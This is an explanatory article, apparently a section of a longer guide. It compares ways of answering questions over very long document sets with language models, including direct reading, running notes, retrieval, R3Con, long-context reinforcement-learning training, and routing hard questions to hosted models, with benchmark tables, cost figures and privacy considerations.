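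The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with each method.

| Average input (tokens) | Direct reading | Running notes | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92,500 | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 905,000 | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 3.7 million | Too long | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 7.8 million | Too long | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Direct reading scores highest overall at both lengths that fit in the context window. Notes score highest beyond that, and also on Chinese company filings at 905,000 tokens, by 56.8% to 50.6%. Retrieval always scores lowest. But for most of the two longest sets, the software returned fewer chunks than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible, so retrieval's scores there partly reflect the settings.

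At about 100,000 tokens, a local model that reads the full text can score higher than a hosted model that uses notes or retrieval instead. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 69.6% this way, more than Gemini did with either method. GPT-5 had the highest score, 82.0%.

Running notes work much less well with local models. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from the same Alibaba laboratory as CorpusQA, reports 15.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with notes at a million tokens. Lu and colleagues also compared this model's notes with its direct reading, on 12 questions per length. At 128,000 tokens, direct reading scored 66.7% against 50.0% for notes, while at a million, notes led by 33.3% to 20.0%. Each gap is only a couple of questions, but the result at 128,000 tokens agrees with the larger test of Gemini. For inputs that fit, running notes are therefore mainly a way to save memory.

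### Selecting and restructuring the text

Separate notes fail when the meaning of one document depends on another. R3Con, the software that Theologitis and colleagues developed, addresses this by reading each document more than once:

1. The model summarises what each document contributes to the question.
2. It rereads each document alongside the summaries of all the others and writes a new summary. It doesn't see its own earlier summary of that document, which might be incomplete or misleading.
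3. It designs a structure for the facts, such as a table with one row per company and one column per type of cash flow.
4. It goes through each document again to fill in the structure.
5. It writes and runs code to work out the answer from the structure and the summaries.

In the *Dracula* example, the captain's log ends with his plan to tie himself to the wheel, and a newspaper reports an unnamed corpse tied to a ship's helm. The second reading lets the model identify the corpse as the captain.

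The table compares R3Con with the best alternative that the researchers tested with all three sizes of Qwen3.5. On Loong, this was CodeAgent, which lets the model explore the documents by writing code. On CorpusQA's set of about a million tokens, it was StructRAG, which restructures each document separately.

| Model | Loong, R3Con | Loong, CodeAgent | CorpusQA, R3Con | CorpusQA, StructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
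| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 19.4% | 49.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.5% | 22.2% | 54.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 50.8% |

On Loong, the 4B model with R3Con scored about as well as the 35B model with CodeAgent. Removing R3Con's summaries lowered the 35B model's Loong score to 24.0%, and removing the structure lowered it to 33.0%. Code isn't always necessary, since the model scored 40.2% on Loong when it answered directly from the summaries and the structure. On the much larger CorpusQA inputs, it scored five points higher with code.

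R3Con clearly beats the other software in the test, but it might not beat a single prompt with all the documents. The main results don't include that comparison, even though many local models can accept Loong's inputs of 50,000 to 250,000 tokens. R3Con has no real advantage on legal cases, where it and CodeAgent both scored 24.3%.

With two rounds of summaries, the model reads everything three times, so the ten short reports would take 300,000 tokens plus the summaries. At the speed Bartlett measured for Qwen3.5-27B on an RTX 3090, that is a little over three minutes of reading, plus the time to write the summaries. The model has to repeat the process for each new question. With the 35B model, one round of summaries did about as well as two and would save a third of the reading.

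### Training the model for long inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers the same long-document question several times, and a program or another language model marks each answer. In the method that *QwenLong-L1.5* uses, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

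*QwenLong-L1.5* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 14,100 questions with inputs averaging 34,000 tokens. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 61.9 to 71.8, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.4. More than half of that gain came from one test of telling similar items apart in artificial conversations. The average gain on the other five was 5.5 points. CorpusQA rose from 71.6 to 81.3, but the team generated some of the training questions in a similar way to CorpusQA's, so the model may have benefited from knowing the format.

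Xiao and colleagues instead split long-context reasoning into five skills: finding a fact, ignoring similar but wrong ones, combining facts from several documents, following logical relations between documents, and calculating with intermediate results. Their training exercises, like their tests, hide questions beside markers in the documents. An exercise might ask for the sum of the answers to the questions beside a certain marker, across every document that contains it. A program can generate thousands of these exercises and compute the answers.

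| Starting model | Six-benchmark average, before and after | Gain (points) | Loong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% → 45.8% | 10.2 | 24.7% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.5% → 45.5% | 4.0 | 34.3% → 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 46.3% → 54.0% | 7.7 | 38.2% → 44.7% |

The 14B model's average gain comes largely from two benchmarks on which it improved by more than 20 points. It gained only 4 points on Loong, the test closest to a folder of business documents. When the exercises that combine several documents were left out of training, the DeepSeek model did worse on Loong and LongBench v2 than it had before any training. This suggests that training on lookup and logic alone can make a model worse.

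#### Teaching a small model to take notes

Training can also improve how a model searches and takes notes. *InfoMem* explains that rewarding only the final answer is a weak way to do this because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the notes were good or barely adequate. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 examples of good note-taking, then rewarded it for valid notes as well as correct answers. The model searches a book, reads short extracts and never has more than 20,000 tokens in its context.

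On 4,708 questions about books, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. GLM-5.3, a model about 100 times larger, scored 74.3% with the whole book in its context. Most of the improvement came from training, since the untrained model scored only two points higher with the same tools than when it read whatever part of the book fitted in a 40,000-token window. The questions were about novels and had short answers, so the result doesn't show that the trained model could count items across ten annual reports.

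Few people can do this kind of training at home; Xiao and colleagues used 64 data-centre processors. Downloading a model that someone else has trained is more practical, and a newer general model may be just as good. *QwenLong-L1.5* reports 55.3% on LongBench v2 for its trained model, while Qwen reports 59.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which came out two months later. The two scores come from different testers and settings, but they fit LongBench Pro's finding that training can matter more than size.

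### Sending the hardest questions to a hosted model

Choosing which questions to send to a hosted model matters as much as choosing the model. Suppose a local model answers 66 of 100 questions correctly, and the user sends 30 of the 100 to a hosted model that correctly answers 60% of the questions the local model got wrong and 90% of those it got right. The total rises to about 70 if the 30 are a random sample, and to 77 if they include 20 of the local model's 34 failures.

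Questions that need many facts or dependent steps, or on which repeated runs disagree, are good candidates for a stronger model. The local model's stated confidence may also help identify them, though its reliability depends on training. Zhang and colleagues trained MEMENTO to state its confidence accurately and had it retry when confidence was low. This raised accuracy by only 1.5 points and increased the cost by about two thirds. A stronger model might correct more of the low-confidence answers than a retry by the same model.

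The fees are modest for occasional use. In the MEMENTO tests, GPT-5.5 cost about 55 cents per question with the whole book in its context, an average of 144,000 tokens, so 30 questions would cost $16.50 and all 100 would cost $55. Agents that explore a large folder cost more. On CorpusQA's million-token set, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% at about $4.90 per question. R3Con with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which could run locally, scored 71% at about $1.30 per question at hosted prices.

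Privacy may matter more than the fees. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the text it reads goes to a hosted model. Sending only the relevant passages reveals less than sending the full documents, and the user can replace names first. However, an unusual revenue figure can identify a company, and a question about how to end a contract reveals that someone is considering it. Some confidentiality agreements forbid sharing even an extract. In that case, the user can take separate notes with the local model, do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, and have a person check the passages that support the answer.
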